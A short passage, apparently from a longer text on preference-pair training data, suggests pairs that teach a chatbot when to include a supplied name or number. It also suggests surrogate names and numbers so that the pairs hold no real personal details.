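A developer who uses masked pairs could add others that teach the model when a detail belongs in the answer. The prompt would supply a name or number, the chosen answer would use it correctly, and the rejected answer would omit it, mask it or put it in the wrong place. Daniel's original vote has this form. If consistent surrogates replaced the names and the number, the pair could teach the chatbot to greet the right doctor without containing anyone's real details.
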